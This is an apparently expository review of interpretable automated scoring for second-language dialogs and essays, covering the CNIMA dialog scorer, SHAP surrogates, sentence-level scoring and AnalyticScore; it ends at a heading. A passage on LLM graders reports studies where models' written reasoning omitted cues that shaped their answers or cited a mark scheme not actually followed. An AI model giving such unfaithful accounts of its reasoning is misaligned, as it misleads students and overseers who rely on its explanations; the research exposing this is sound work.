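*An Interpretable and Crosslingual Method for Evaluating Second-Language Dialogues* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) moves from English to Chinese and adds two things the English study lacked, automated marking of features and an overall score. Its dataset, CNIMA, contains 10,908 dialogs, averaging six turns, cut from longer conversations between learners of Mandarin. In one role-play, a learner asks a friend for a bank card to pay an examination fee.

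Two native speakers marked the same features and labels in each dialog and gave it an overall score, from 1 (a failed conversation) to 5 (smooth and pleasant throughout). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was .66 for the features, .67 for the labels and .61 for the overall score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Gao, Wu and colleagues call this a good consensus, but it also means that the overall score a program has to predict was often open to dispute. When the annotators disagreed about that score, two of the researchers read their written reasons and chose the final one.

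The automated scorer works in three steps:

1. A model marks the 17 features in the transcript.
2. A model predicts the four labels, using the marked features.
3. A model predicts the overall score, using the labels.

The researchers tried BERT, which they trained on part of the data, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI LLM that they gave instructions and one worked example. They also tried logistic regression for the second and third steps, giving it only the feature counts at the second step and only the four labels at the third. BERT and GPT-4o received the dialog again at every step, along with the results so far.

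| Features marked by | Labels and score predicted by | Last step reads the dialog | F1, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features or labels | BERT | Yes | .379 |
| No features or labels | GPT-4o | Yes | .585 |
| People | Logistic regression | No | .772 |
| People | BERT | Yes | .860 |
| People | GPT-4o | Yes | .842 |
| BERT | Logistic regression | No | .329 |
| BERT | BERT | Yes | .807 |
| GPT-4o | Logistic regression | No | .667 |
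| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Yes | .791 |

Scoring through the features and labels more than doubled BERT's F1 and raised GPT-4o's from .585 to .791. Without any training data, GPT-4o did almost as well as BERT, so the method could be relatively easy to adapt to another language.

The researchers also measured how much each label counted towards the overall score. In logistic regression, topic management had a weight of .643, tone .357, opening .081 and closing .079. Topic also ranked first and tone second in two other simple classifiers. The order makes sense, since few of these short pieces can contain the beginning or end of a conversation.

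Learners should not treat the weights as advice, because they show how much each label matters to the score but not whether it raises or lowers it. A high tone label means informal speech, which suited these chats between friends but might not suit a job interview. The weights also come from the version in which people marked the features and logistic regression did the scoring, so they do not describe how BERT or GPT-4o produced their more accurate scores.

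Some feature names fit Chinese less well than English. Chinese verbs have no tenses, so the Chinese examples for "tense choice" are time expressions such as "right now". Gao, Wu and colleagues write that tense choice and code-switching were strong features only in English, but both also appear in their table of the most influential features for Chinese. Feedback in the next turn and reference words ranked highly in both languages.

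### Did the named features determine the score?

Gao, Wu and colleagues call the method interpretable because a teacher or learner can look at the features and labels to see what went wrong. This is a fair description of the version with logistic regression, whose last step uses only the four labels. The versions with BERT and GPT-4o can also score the dialog directly from its text. If one of them gives a dialog a 2 for topic management and a 3 overall, the low topic label may not be the reason for the 3, because the model might have given the same overall score whatever the label was.

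GPT-4o scored much more accurately when it had the results of the earlier steps, so those results must have changed many of its scores. But this doesn't show whether the features or the labels made the difference, or whether a low topic label lowered the score of any particular dialog.

F1 dropped the most for the version that has to rely on the named features when software marked them. It fell from .772 with human marks to .667 with GPT-4o's marks and .329 with BERT's. The researchers say simple classifiers tolerate noise less well because they can't go back to the dialog. That can't fully explain the drop, because BERT marked the features more accurately than GPT-4o, with an F1 of .79 compared with .63 when averaged over all 17 features in the published tables. BERT may have missed features in a consistent way that shifted the counts, or there may be an error in the experiment.

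The tables call for some caution. The text gives the two averages as .89 and .81, which the tables don't support. BERT's F1 for backchannels is listed as .875, but F1 can't be higher than both precision and recall, which were .824 and .731.

A fairly simple experiment could settle whether the labels determine the score. Researchers could leave a dialog's text unchanged, raise its topic label from 2 to 4 just before the last step, and measure the change in the overall score. If the score rises by about as much as scores differ between dialogs actually labeled 2 and 4, the label accounts for that difference. If it barely moves, the model is scoring from the text, and telling the learner that topic management lowered the score would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

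They could also run the last step on the labels alone. Four labels with five values each allow only 625 combinations, so developers could list the score for every combination, even if GPT-4o produced the scores. If F1 stayed near .80, the last step would not need the dialog. The first two steps would still need checking, but a learner could see exactly how the labels led to the score. CNIMA and its code are public, so neither test would require new recordings.

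### Speakers, transcripts and shared scores

The researchers divided CNIMA into training, development and test sets in the ratio 7:1:2, but they do not report keeping each speaker or conversation within one set. About 2,900 of the dialogs are new and came from only 20 learners working in pairs. If each learner had one partner, that is roughly 290 dialogs per pair, so a random division would almost certainly put every pair in both the training and the test data. A trained model could then do well on the test by recognising a pair and predicting its usual score, which would not work for new learners.

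One result supports this concern. Given the human-marked features, BERT predicted the four labels with an F1 of .98 to .99, although the annotators' agreement on those labels was only .67. The researchers had settled disagreements by using the most common label from the rest of the same conversation, so a model that could identify the conversation could predict even the disputed labels. BERT can't have identified it from the words alone, since it reached only about .40 with the raw text. But annotators worked in fixed pairs for every 40 dialogs, and their marking habits could have helped BERT identify the conversation.

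The concern applies to BERT and logistic regression, which were trained on the data. It applies much less to GPT-4o, which was given only one example, so GPT-4o's improvement from .585 to .791 is more convincing. Splitting the data so that no speaker appears in both the training and test sets would show how much of BERT's lead is real.

All of these results also start from transcripts that people typed. Gao, Wu and colleagues warn that speech recognition could add a lot of noise to transcripts of learners' conversations. Backchannels may be especially prone to errors because they are short and often overlap with the other person's speech. The framework has no label for turn-taking, which avoids inferring timing from a transcript but leaves out something that many human rating scales include.

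Finally, the labels and the overall score apply to the whole dialog rather than to each speaker, so a hesitant learner would get the same score as a skilful partner. A pair who are practising could discuss a shared score, but an admissions test would need features attributed to each speaker and an estimate of how far one person's performance depended on the other's.

### Language models as raters of conversation

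In other recent work, LLMs judge conversations directly. *Moderation Matters* (2025) used GPT-4o to score group discussions by learners of English on the same five-point scale of overall quality. It prompted the model for a score and a rationale based on each participant's utterances. The prompt still described the input as a Chinese conversation, apparently a leftover from the earlier work. GPT-4o may not have used the rationale to reach the score, just as the three-step scorer may not have used its labels.

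*Learning in Blocks* (2026) describes a practice system in which several different LLMs debate a learner's spoken conversation and score it against rubrics aligned with the CEFR. Learners must score 70 percent to move on, so an unreliable score could hold someone back or let them advance too early. An LLM's rating can vary with the prompt's wording and the model, and between runs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) is a tutorial on separating these sources of variation when LLMs rate how appropriate learners' language is.

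Readable measurements can also produce most of a score, with an LLM adding a little. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, scored the fluency of 130 learners in role-plays with an interviewer. About 80 trained raters had scored each recording. The main scorer averaged five standardised features: the share of time spent silent, the number of words between pauses, speech rate, the rate of long pauses, and the speech recogniser's confidence. Uehara, who works for the company Aflo Technologies, used earlier research to decide in advance whether each feature should raise or lower the score, and did not fit any weights to the human ratings.

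This average correlated at .764 with the raters' mean fluency score. Adding one fluency judgment by an LLM raised the correlation to .818, a closer match to the mean than 81 percent of the individual raters achieved. The LLM's judgments were no better when it was shown exactly where each pause occurred than when it was given summary statistics about the pauses.

But Uehara removed the interviewer's turns before scoring, so this scorer, like the one for ETS's practice job interview, measures delivery, not interaction. The same raters also scored each learner's involvement, so researchers could use these recordings to test whether features of the exchange, such as backchannels and response times, predict something that fluency does not.

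## Can an opaque scoring model be explained after the fact?

A testing organisation can keep an accurate neural scorer and explain its scores afterwards. ETS researchers tried this by drawing attention maps for learners' dialogs, and developers can also ask an LLM to write reasons for a score. A surrogate model has an advantage over both methods because it produces its own scores, so developers can compare them with the opaque model's and reject a surrogate whose scores don't match.

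### Surrogates and Shapley values

To build a surrogate, developers run the opaque model on a large set of essays and record its scores. They then measure named features of the same essays and fit a second model that predicts the recorded scores from those features. They do not use the human scores at this stage.

The simplest surrogate is a regression formula whose weights anyone can read. A more flexible model may reproduce the scores better, but then people need a way to tell how much each feature contributed. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses Shapley values for this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide a joint gain among the members of a team.

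In an invented example, a surrogate uses two features, varied vocabulary (A) and linking words (B). It predicts a score of 3.0 for an essay with neither, 3.6 with only A, 3.2 with only B and 4.2 with both. Together the features add 1.2 points, but each adds more when the other is present, so there is no obvious way to split the gain between them. Shapley's method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's contribution across those orders.

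| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3.6 − 3.0 = 0.6 | 4.2 − 3.6 = 0.6 |
| B, then A | 4.2 − 3.2 = 1.0 | 3.2 − 3.0 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A therefore gets a credit of 0.8 and B a credit of 0.4, which add up to the 1.2 points gained. With $n$ features, the credit of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

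Here $F$ is the full set of features and $v(S)$ is the model's predicted score given only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

A scoring model needs a value for every feature, so developers can't just leave one out. A common version of SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from a sample of other essays and averages the resulting predictions. The credits then show how this essay's features moved its score away from the average prediction for the sample. For a weighted sum of standardised features, a reader could work out the same credits from the formula, but SHAP becomes useful when the features interact.

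People can easily mistake the credits for advice. Linking words have a credit of 0.4 in the example, but removing them from this essay would lower its score by 0.6 points. An essay with neither feature would gain only 0.2 points if the writer added linking words.

Features that usually occur together cause a more serious problem. Suppose almost every real essay has both A and B or neither. The data then contain very little information about essays with only one of them, and a second surrogate might predict 3.2 for A alone and 3.6 for B alone. It would reproduce the opaque model's scores on real essays just as well as the first surrogate. But it would give A a credit of 0.4 and B a credit of 0.8, so a student would be told that B mattered more, whereas the first surrogate gave more credit to A.

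### An early use on school essays

Kumar and Boulanger (2020), in *Explainable Automated Essay Scoring*, applied SHAP to a neural network that scored the style of short stories about patience by American seventh-graders. The network's inputs were named linguistic measurements rather than raw text, so SHAP could explain it without a surrogate model. They reported which features mattered most overall, which mattered for a particular essay, and which ranges of values raised or lowered the score. They also found that faster versions of SHAP, some up to a thousand times faster, were as accurate as the slow general one. Speed matters if students are to get feedback while they write.

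Kumar and Boulanger began with 1,592 measurements and cut them to 282, partly by keeping only the one that came first in the data file from any pair that correlated above .7. This may reduce accuracy only a little, but it means that which name could appear in a student's explanation depended on the order of the columns. They left it to other work to put the measurements into language that students understand and to test whether the feedback improves their writing.

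### Six neural scorers and 61 readable features

A network that reads raw text has no named features to which SHAP could attribute a score, so it needs a surrogate. Hemenway and Wolfe, of Pearson and the University of Iowa, tested how good such surrogates can be. They used about 12,700 responses to each of three writing tasks in grades 6 and 8. Human raters had scored every response for Expression, which covers analysis, development, organisation and style, and for Conventions, which covers grammar, mechanics and usage.

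The researchers trained six models, one for each trait of each task, using DeBERTa, a neural language model in the same family as BERT. The models were used only for research and never to determine students' reported scores. The QWK between the models' scores and the human scores ranged from about .78 to .89.

Hemenway and Wolfe then measured 61 readable features of each response and tried four ways of reproducing DeBERTa's scores from them. They judged each one by

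$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (d_k - s_k)^2}{\sum_k (d_k - m)^2}$$

Here $d_k$ is DeBERTa's score for response $k$, $s_k$ is the surrogate's prediction of that score, and $m$ is DeBERTa's average score. A value of 1 means the surrogate reproduces every score exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average.

| Surrogate | Use of the 61 features | $R^2$ across the six models |
|---|---|---|
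| Theory-driven groups | Averages of six groups chosen in advance, combined by regression | .33–.57 |
| Clusters | Averages of groups of correlated features, combined by regression | .26–.55 |
| Factor analysis | Up to eight underlying dimensions, combined by regression | .43–.86 |
| Random forest | All features separately, combined by 100 decision trees | .81–.95 |

A decision tree sorts responses by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether the average sentence has more than 15 words, and a random forest averages the predictions of many trees. The forest did best for all six models, although its test was harder. Hemenway and Wolfe measured its $R^2$ on a fifth of the responses, held out from fitting, but measured the other three on the same responses used to fit them.

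Their main recommendation, based on this comparison, is that researchers establish fidelity before asking which features matter. The six theory-driven groups have clear names and would have made a simple explanation, but that explanation would have accounted for little more than half of the variation in the scores at best.

The simpler surrogates used averaged features, which may have lost information, so the forest's lead does not show that DeBERTa's scoring is too complicated for a readable formula. The clustering method grouped features that correlated strongly in either direction and then averaged them. Hemenway and Wolfe describe no step that reversed the signs, so two features that were near-opposites would have cancelled each other out. This could have happened to the readability measures, since Flesch Reading Ease rises as a text gets easier and the Flesch–Kincaid grade level falls.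 The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the forest won because it allows for nonlinear relationships and interactions, or because the averaging lost information. An ordinary regression on all 61 features would have helped to separate these explanations.

The forest is also hard to interpret. It has a hundred trees, each of which can be ten splits deep and have up to 1,024 endpoints. Hemenway and Wolfe needed SHAP to explain this surrogate, so the final list of features is two steps removed from DeBERTa.

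Even an $R^2$ of .81 leaves sizeable errors for individual students. The surrogate's scores would typically differ from the model's by about 0.44 standard deviations of the model's scores. If that standard deviation were one point, the typical gap would be almost half a point. An $R^2$ of .95 would halve the gap. A developer studying thousands of responses can tolerate such errors, but a candidate just below a pass mark might get an explanation of a score that the model never gave. Hemenway and Wolfe suggest that future work look for the responses on which the surrogate and the model disagree.

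### Familiar names and unfamiliar measurements

"Cohesion strength" had the highest average SHAP credit in all six analyses, ignoring whether it raised or lowered scores. "Response completeness" was consistently near the top. For both features, the software measured something much simpler than the strengths their names suggest.

| Feature | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Cohesion strength | Shared words in neighbouring sentences, combined with the number of sentences |
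| Response completeness | Number of sentences, with the full value from five upwards |
| Sophisticated words | Words on a fixed list or longer than eight letters |
| Analytical sophistication | Sophisticated words, academic words and complex sentences combined |
| Evidence strength | Phrases that refer to a text, combined with response completeness |
| Word-form consistency | Share of words that are already in their dictionary form |

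Cohesion strength and response completeness both depend on the number of sentences, so the best-supported interpretation is that fuller responses got higher scores. This pattern is familiar from feature-based scorers, but the label "cohesion" obscures it. A teacher who read that the model "values cohesion" might tell students to connect their ideas better, even though length partly explains the higher scores.

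The overlap also affects the SHAP credits. The software computed many features from other features, and the version of SHAP that Hemenway and Wolfe used replaces one feature's value without changing the rest. The forest can therefore end up scoring a response with the completeness of a single sentence and the cohesion strength of ten. No student could write that response, and the training data contained nothing like it. Hemenway and Wolfe warn that when features are correlated, the importance values don't divide the scores into unique causes.

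Expression and Conventions scores relied on much the same features. The two traits shared 17, 15 and 18 of their 20 most important features on the three tasks, whereas two lists of 20 drawn at random from the 61 features would share about seven. The traits differed mostly in emphasis, with vocabulary and indicators of analysis counting for more in Expression, and clause length, readability and sentence control counting for more in Conventions. This comparison is fairly rough because the researchers did not rescale the importance values, so features would tend to look more important for a trait whose scores varied more.

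Shared features are not necessarily a fault, because students who develop their ideas well often control their sentences well too, as Hemenway and Wolfe point out. The overlap may also come from the human raters. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Banno, Knill and Gales, 2026) describes how a rater's overall impression of a text can influence the scores for its separate qualities. A model trained on such scores would learn the same pattern. Hemenway and Wolfe explained only DeBERTa's scores. Fitting the same kind of forest to the human scores would have shown whether the raters' Conventions scores also rose with cohesion strength.

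### Why Conventions matched its rubric so poorly

Hemenway and Wolfe also checked whether the important features were ones the rubric calls for. A single researcher listed in advance which features could represent each part of each rubric. For each model, they then calculated what share of the 15 most important features' total importance belonged to features on the list. The share was 90 to 95 percent for Expression and only 12 to 18 percent for Conventions.

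Much of the contrast, which seems to count against the Conventions models, could arise even if the models for the two traits behaved identically. Suppose that, for both traits, cohesion strength has an importance of 0.30, expressive range 0.10 and syntactic control 0.05. If the first two are on the Expression list and only the third is on the Conventions list, the listed features account for 89 percent of the total importance for Expression and 11 percent for Conventions. The models for the two traits share most of their leading features, so the real figures partly reflect which list contained those features.

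The high figure for Expression isn't very reassuring either. The researchers designed several of the combined features with the rubrics in mind, and they call the comparison descriptive, not independent evidence of validity. "Expressive range", for example, combines varied vocabulary with the rate of sophisticated words, so a response full of long words can appear to have good style. They also report no baseline, such as the share that a random set of 15 features would have reached.

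They offer three possible reasons for the low Conventions figure but can't tell from their data which apply. The models may really have relied on general qualities of the writing. The features for grammar and mechanics may have been too weak to represent the trait. Or the researcher's list may have left out legitimate connections.

There is good reason to suspect the features. The grammar check covered only some patterns of subject-verb agreement, and Hemenway and Wolfe describe no spelling check. Word-form consistency does not measure correctness. "My two dog bark" would get the highest possible value because every word is in its dictionary form, while "my two dogs barked" would get half that. If DeBERTa penalised spelling mistakes, SHAP could not have attributed this to spelling, because there was no spelling feature.

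But weak features can't be the full explanation, because the surrogates still reproduced at least 81 percent of the variation in the Conventions scores. If DeBERTa was counting errors that the features missed, those errors must have been largely predictable from other features, such as the number of sentences. This may well be true of these students. But at most about a fifth of the variation can then come from DeBERTa scoring students differently than the general features would predict, for example when a student writes little but correctly, or writes a lot with many mistakes.

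The list may also have been too narrow. A student who leaves out full stops may end up with fewer detected sentences, which would lower both response completeness and cohesion strength. The importance of these features might therefore partly reflect punctuation, which belongs under Conventions. Hemenway and Wolfe call for better measures of grammar, spelling and punctuation before anyone decides whether the models are invalid.

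### Testing the explanation on the model itself

A high $R^2$ shows that the features can closely predict the scores, but it doesn't show how DeBERTa computes them, since the model received only the students' words and none of the 61 measurements. Hemenway and Wolfe state this limit explicitly. Their surrogates describe the model's behaviour on ordinary responses, where good vocabulary, length and correct grammar tend to occur together, so the model could be using any of them or something nobody measured.

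Developers could learn more by editing responses and rescoring them with DeBERTa. They could correct every spelling and grammar mistake and change nothing else. The model would have a serious validity problem if the Conventions scores barely moved, whereas a clear rise would suggest that the low correspondence figure is due more to the features or the list. Developers could also add a few correct sentences to a response to see how much length alone raises its Conventions score. The surrogate can suggest which edits to try, but developers need DeBERTa's scores to measure their effects.

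Failing to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model is risky because an unfaithful explanation can still persuade people. *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring* (2026) found that disclosing the SHAP mechanism raised people's trust in the scores.

Another option is to look inside the network. *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics of Transformer Based Automated Essay Scoring Models* (Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé, 2023) does this with versions of Longformer, a neural language model for long texts, trained to score organisation, main idea, support and language. It extracts components from the network's activations, the numbers computed internally while processing an essay, and matches them with groups of features that people can understand. This gets closer to the computation than a surrogate fitted only to the final scores. Still, a component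 that rises and falls with essay length may respond to something else that accompanies length, so a match would also need to be tested by intervention.

The same difficulty appears when the opaque scorer is a group of people. In comparative judgment, raters repeatedly choose the better of two essays, and a statistical model turns these choices into scores. Raters don't fill in a rubric, so the scores come without reasons. In *Explaining Holistic Essay Scores in Comparative Judgment Assessments by Predicting Scores on Rubrics*, De Vrindt and colleagues (2025) predicted rubric scores from linguistic features of Dutch essays. The predictions were moderately accurate for relevant rubric scores and helped to explain the overall scores, despite some biases. Talsania and colleagues object that this approach assumes that the rubric's qualities caused the raters' choices. Predicted organisation scores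 may correlate with overall scores even if vocabulary mainly influenced the raters' choices.

### Scoring sentence by sentence

A student who learns that cohesion raised an essay's score still doesn't know which sentences to work on. In *Through the Sentence Lens*, Mora Melanchthon, Keller and Horbach (2026) argue that existing methods either give counterintuitive explanations or are too complex for classrooms. They criticise feature importance as well as gradient-based methods, which trace how sensitive a score is to each part of the text. They train models to score single sentences instead.

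Raters score whole essays, so there are no sentence scores to learn from. Mora Melanchthon and colleagues derive substitutes, which they call pseudo scores, by ablation, which means removing part of something to see what difference it makes. Suppose an essay has a score of 4, and a scorer would give it only 3.7 without its third sentence. That sentence has helped the essay, whereas a sentence whose removal would raise the score has harmed it. The researchers trained their sentence models on the pseudo scores and compared them with ordinary whole-essay models on two collections of essays, one by American school students and one by learners of English. They also compared the sentence scores with human judgments.

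They found a trade-off between scoring the whole essay accurately and giving detail about its sentences, but the trade-off depended on the trait. For language quality, most of the sentence models did about as well as the whole-essay model. For content, the method worked better on tasks with shorter texts.

This pattern makes sense because a wrong verb ending is visible in its own sentence, while the value of an argument depends on what surrounds it. A sentence may look strong alone but repeat a point from two paragraphs earlier, and this can happen more easily in longer essays. Sentence scores therefore seem promising for feedback on grammar and word choice, but less reliable for showing teachers which parts of a long argument are weak.

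If a program computes the essay's score from the sentence scores, a student can see exactly how much each sentence counted, which a surrogate cannot guarantee. The student still cannot see why a sentence got its score, because a neural model produced it. The training targets are also uncertain, since removing a sentence can damage the sentences around it. If the next sentence begins with "This", the drop in score may reflect the missing reference more than the quality of the removed sentence.

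Sentence scores and feature credits also leave out different information, as Kumar and Boulanger noted when discussing Revision Assistant. This commercial program from Turnitin attached experts' comments to the sentences that most influenced a rubric score. Its features were mostly short strings of words and letters, which can locate a problem but not describe it, whereas Kumar and Boulanger's own measurements could describe a problem, such as limited vocabulary, without locating it. They proposed combining the two approaches so that a program could identify a weak sentence and explain its problem. Developers could check such a comment fairly easily by rewriting the sentence as advised and rescoring the essay.

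## Can language models score in steps that people can check?

An LLM can score an essay and give reasons for the score in the same reply. The reasons may sound plausible without reflecting how the LLM arrived at the score, because it generates them like any other text, by predicting likely words. Some developers therefore use the LLM only to make specific judgments about the text, such as whether an answer states a particular idea, and calculate the score from those judgments with a formula that anyone can follow. This lets people check much more of the scoring process, though not all of it.

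### Testing an LLM's stated reasons

Experiments on other tasks give reason to doubt that an LLM's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a paper on LLMs that judge summaries, reviews several of these experiments. Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues in their questions, such as by making (A) the right option in every worked example. The cues influenced the LLMs' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Newer reasoning models also rarely mentioned hints that had clearly affected their answers. Citing Turpin's experiments, Kim and colleagues call the reasons an LLM writes on request a notable example of unfaithful explanation.

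Studies of grading often test only whether a model's reasons are plausible. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) describes a small model that learned from a teacher LLM to score essays and give reasons. GPT-4o compared 1,000 of the small model's explanations with the teacher's and judged 66.7 percent of them at least as accurate. *Unveiling Scoring Processes* asks LLMs to write out the rubrics they use to score, but these rubrics are also self-reports.

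*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) examined whether LLMs and human raters who give similar scores also give similar reasons. Seven LLMs scored emails by 30 American college students learning Chinese, and the researchers measured how close the LLMs' reasons were in meaning to those of a certified rater (maximum 1). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average similarity was .57 when its score matched the rater's and .62 when it was one point off. GPT-3.5's averages were .46 and .54. The reasons were therefore no more similar when the scores matched. The measure is crude because "good grammar" and "poor grammar" concern the same subject and may count as similar. The researchers also removed common function words using a standard list that includes "not".

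A better test is to change the text and see whether the score changes. In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) used LLMs to alter particular qualities of essays. Scorers like BERT responded mainly to features of individual sentences, while LLMs such as GPT-4 responded to accuracy, organisation and complexity of language. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) tests the reasons LLMs give when they score lesson transcripts for teaching quality. The LLMs rank the sentences that supposedly mattered, and the researchers delete sentences to see whether the scores change. They also compare these rankings with rankings from SHAP, and report that the LLMs' reasons match the models' behaviour in some conditions but not others.

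### Changing the mark scheme

In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the English examination board AQA, edited the mark scheme for school biology questions rather than the students' answers. Each edit changed the correct mark by a known amount, and the team divided the change in the LLM's mark by the change in the correct one. A ratio of 1 means that the LLM followed the new scheme exactly. Suppose a new scheme doubles the value of every point, so that an answer worth 3 marks is now worth 6. An LLM that gives the answer 3 marks under the old scheme and 4 under the new one has a ratio of one third.

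When the researchers shifted the mark bands, the ratio for an off-the-shelf LLM with 8 billion parameters differed from its target of 1 by only .09 on average. When they rescaled the points, it differed by .73, and the best of six trained versions still differed by .50. An LLM can therefore cite the mark scheme to explain a mark that partly follows a scale it learned earlier.

Wu and colleagues also developed a way to find where the written reasoning goes wrong. After each step, they measured how likely the LLM was to give each possible mark if it stopped there. If a step moved the expected mark away from the examiner's, they had the LLM rewrite that step, and they kept the revision for training if it could lead to the correct mark. Together with a second phase of training, this raised QWK on unseen biology questions from .524 to .575. The probabilities also show whether a step changed the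 expected mark, which nobody can tell from its wording. The mark-scheme test shows only that the rule affected the mark, not that the written reasons did.

### Looking for separate criteria inside the model

An explanation that lists grammar, vocabulary and cohesion implies that each one affected the score separately. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for these separate effects inside 25 open language models. They took 26 strong answers to a Taiwanese test of academic English and had an LLM worsen each answer on one criterion at a time. Two trained graders identified the worsened criterion in all 104 altered versions.

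The researchers then compared each model's internal numbers for the original answers with those for the altered ones. The average difference for grammar, for instance, was a pattern they could add back while the model scored an answer with bad grammar. Adding the matching pattern raised the score by 0.17 to 0.36 points for five of the six criteria, but adding the pattern for a different criterion worked almost as well. The matching pattern's average advantage was 0.007 points, less than 2 percent of its effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that rubric criteria do not work as separate controls in these models, perhaps because human raters' scores for different criteria also tend to be correlated.

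The test is limited because it measured only one overall score. Better vocabulary should raise an essay's overall score even if the essay's main weakness is grammar, so a scorer that judged every criterion separately could produce a similar result. A more informative test would measure whether the grammar pattern changes a grammar score but not a vocabulary score. The models also had at most about 10 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions, and their scores typically correlated with human scores at only .41.

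Evidence from *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) is more favourable to LLM graders. Six LLMs scored answers that other LLMs had written. Within each question, longer answers scored higher, with typical correlations of .60 to .74. Yet three sets of answers of about 520 characters averaged .868, while three sets of about 230 characters averaged .875. The paper concludes that the graders rewarded answers for covering the rubric criteria, and that longer answers simply tended to cover more of them. This is plausible, but different models wrote the long and the short answers. If the long ones covered fewer criteria, the graders could have made up the difference by rewarding length.

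### Whose weights?

Even an LLM that responds to the right qualities may weigh them differently from human raters. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models*, a conference paper from April 2026, compares how human raters and Qwen, an LLM from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students, and relates the scores to 16 features of the texts. The overall scores were highly consistent. But Qwen gave more weight to accurate grammar, sophisticated vocabulary and complex sentences, especially in high-scoring essays, and complex vocabulary could make up for errors in its scoring. Human raters tolerated minor errors and emphasized content and visual presentation more.

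Part of the difference may come from what each rater could see, since an LLM that receives typed text can't judge handwriting. Still, a student whose teacher relied on Qwen's scores might learn to use longer words when human raters would prefer better ideas, and the teacher couldn't see this from the high overall agreement. *Opening the Blackbox of LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), by Manru Wang and colleagues, also studies how LLM scorers weight textual features. Huang and colleagues classify that work as observational because it analyses the scores without intervening in the model.

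Developers can have an LLM report only what is in a text, then fit a simple formula that predicts human scores from those reports. The formula's weights reflect human priorities instead of the LLM's own weighting, and anyone can read them.

### Four principles

Kim and colleagues turned their list of what test takers, developers and score users need into four requirements for a scorer.

| Principle | Requirement | Example that fails |
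|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation accurately reflects the computation behind the score | Reasons that an LLM writes on request |
| Groundedness | The first features computed are identifiable elements of the student's work and the task, in terms people understand | A neural network's measure of how similar two sentences are |
| Traceability | The scorer consists of well-defined reasoning steps with clearly specified inputs | A single network that turns text into a score |
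| Interchangeability | A person can carry out any of the steps and substitute the result | A step that combines hundreds of features |

Together, the steps must account for the whole score, although some of the numbers computed within a step may be unreadable. Feature importance values, highlighted words and confidence figures don't meet the last three requirements because they don't divide the scoring into steps that a person could take over.

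Dividing the work between several LLM calls does not make every step checkable either. *AutoSCORE* (2026) has one LLM agent identify the parts of an answer relevant to the rubric and another assign the score. This mostly improved agreement with human scores, especially for complex rubrics and smaller LLMs. But people cannot see how the second agent gets from those parts to the score. The CNIMA pipeline for dialogs has the same limitation when GPT-4o performs its last step.

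### How AnalyticScore works

Kim and colleagues built AnalyticScore to meet all four requirements. They tested it on answers of one to five sentences, which raters score mainly for correct content and reasoning. It works in three phases:

1. **Finding statements.** An LLM reads up to 1,000 student answers to a question and lists 15 short statements that many students make and that distinguish one answer from another. Each statement must contain a single idea. This phase uses no human scores, and test developers can edit the list.
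2. **Labelling answers.** For each answer and each statement, an LLM chooses a label. A 2 means that the answer directly paraphrases the statement, a 1 that it paraphrases only the main parts, and a 0 that it does neither, even if it may imply the statement. The LLM writes a short explanation before choosing, but the program discards it. The program repeats the request until one label has come up three times.
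3. **Scoring.** A formula adds up a weight for each label and compares the sum with a set of thresholds. Software learns the weights and thresholds from answers that people have scored.

In symbols, the sum for an answer $r$ is

$$\eta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_{i,\,f(r,c_i)}$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th of $k$ statements, $f(r,c_i)$ is the label of the answer for that statement, and $w$ is the weight that belongs to the label. The method is called ordinal logistic regression. Each statement has a separate weight for each of its three labels, so a partial paraphrase need not earn half as much as a full one.

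### One answer, step by step

Suppose a science test asks why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room. A student writes, "The metal takes the heat out of your hand really fast. They were both in the same drawer all night." The table shows an invented scorer with only four statements.

| Statement | Answer's label | Weight for 0 | Weight for 1 | Weight for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
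| Heat moves from the hand to the spoon | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Metal conducts heat better than wood | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Both spoons are at the same temperature | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| The metal spoon is colder than the wooden one | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |

The sum is 1.0 + 0.6 + 0 + 0 = 1.6. If the thresholds for scores of 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the answer gets a 2.

A teacher might object that spoons left in the same drawer all night are obviously at the same temperature. Changing the third label from 0 to 2 would raise the sum to 2.8 and the score to 3. Changing it to 1 would give a sum of 2.1, and changing only the second label to 2 would give 2.4, so either change would leave the score at 2. The student can therefore see which objections are worth raising. AnalyticScore's own explanations include such alternatives, which are exact because the program recalculates the score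 with the new label.

The fourth statement is a mistake that many students might make. Because AnalyticScore takes its statements from students' answers, a common misconception can become a feature with a negative weight, which could be useful for feedback. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, LLMs that graded a university software course identified misconceptions only 5 to 7 percent of the time, substantially less often than the instructors. Their feedback could be accurate about what students had left out but miss what they had misunderstood.

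### Where the opacity remains

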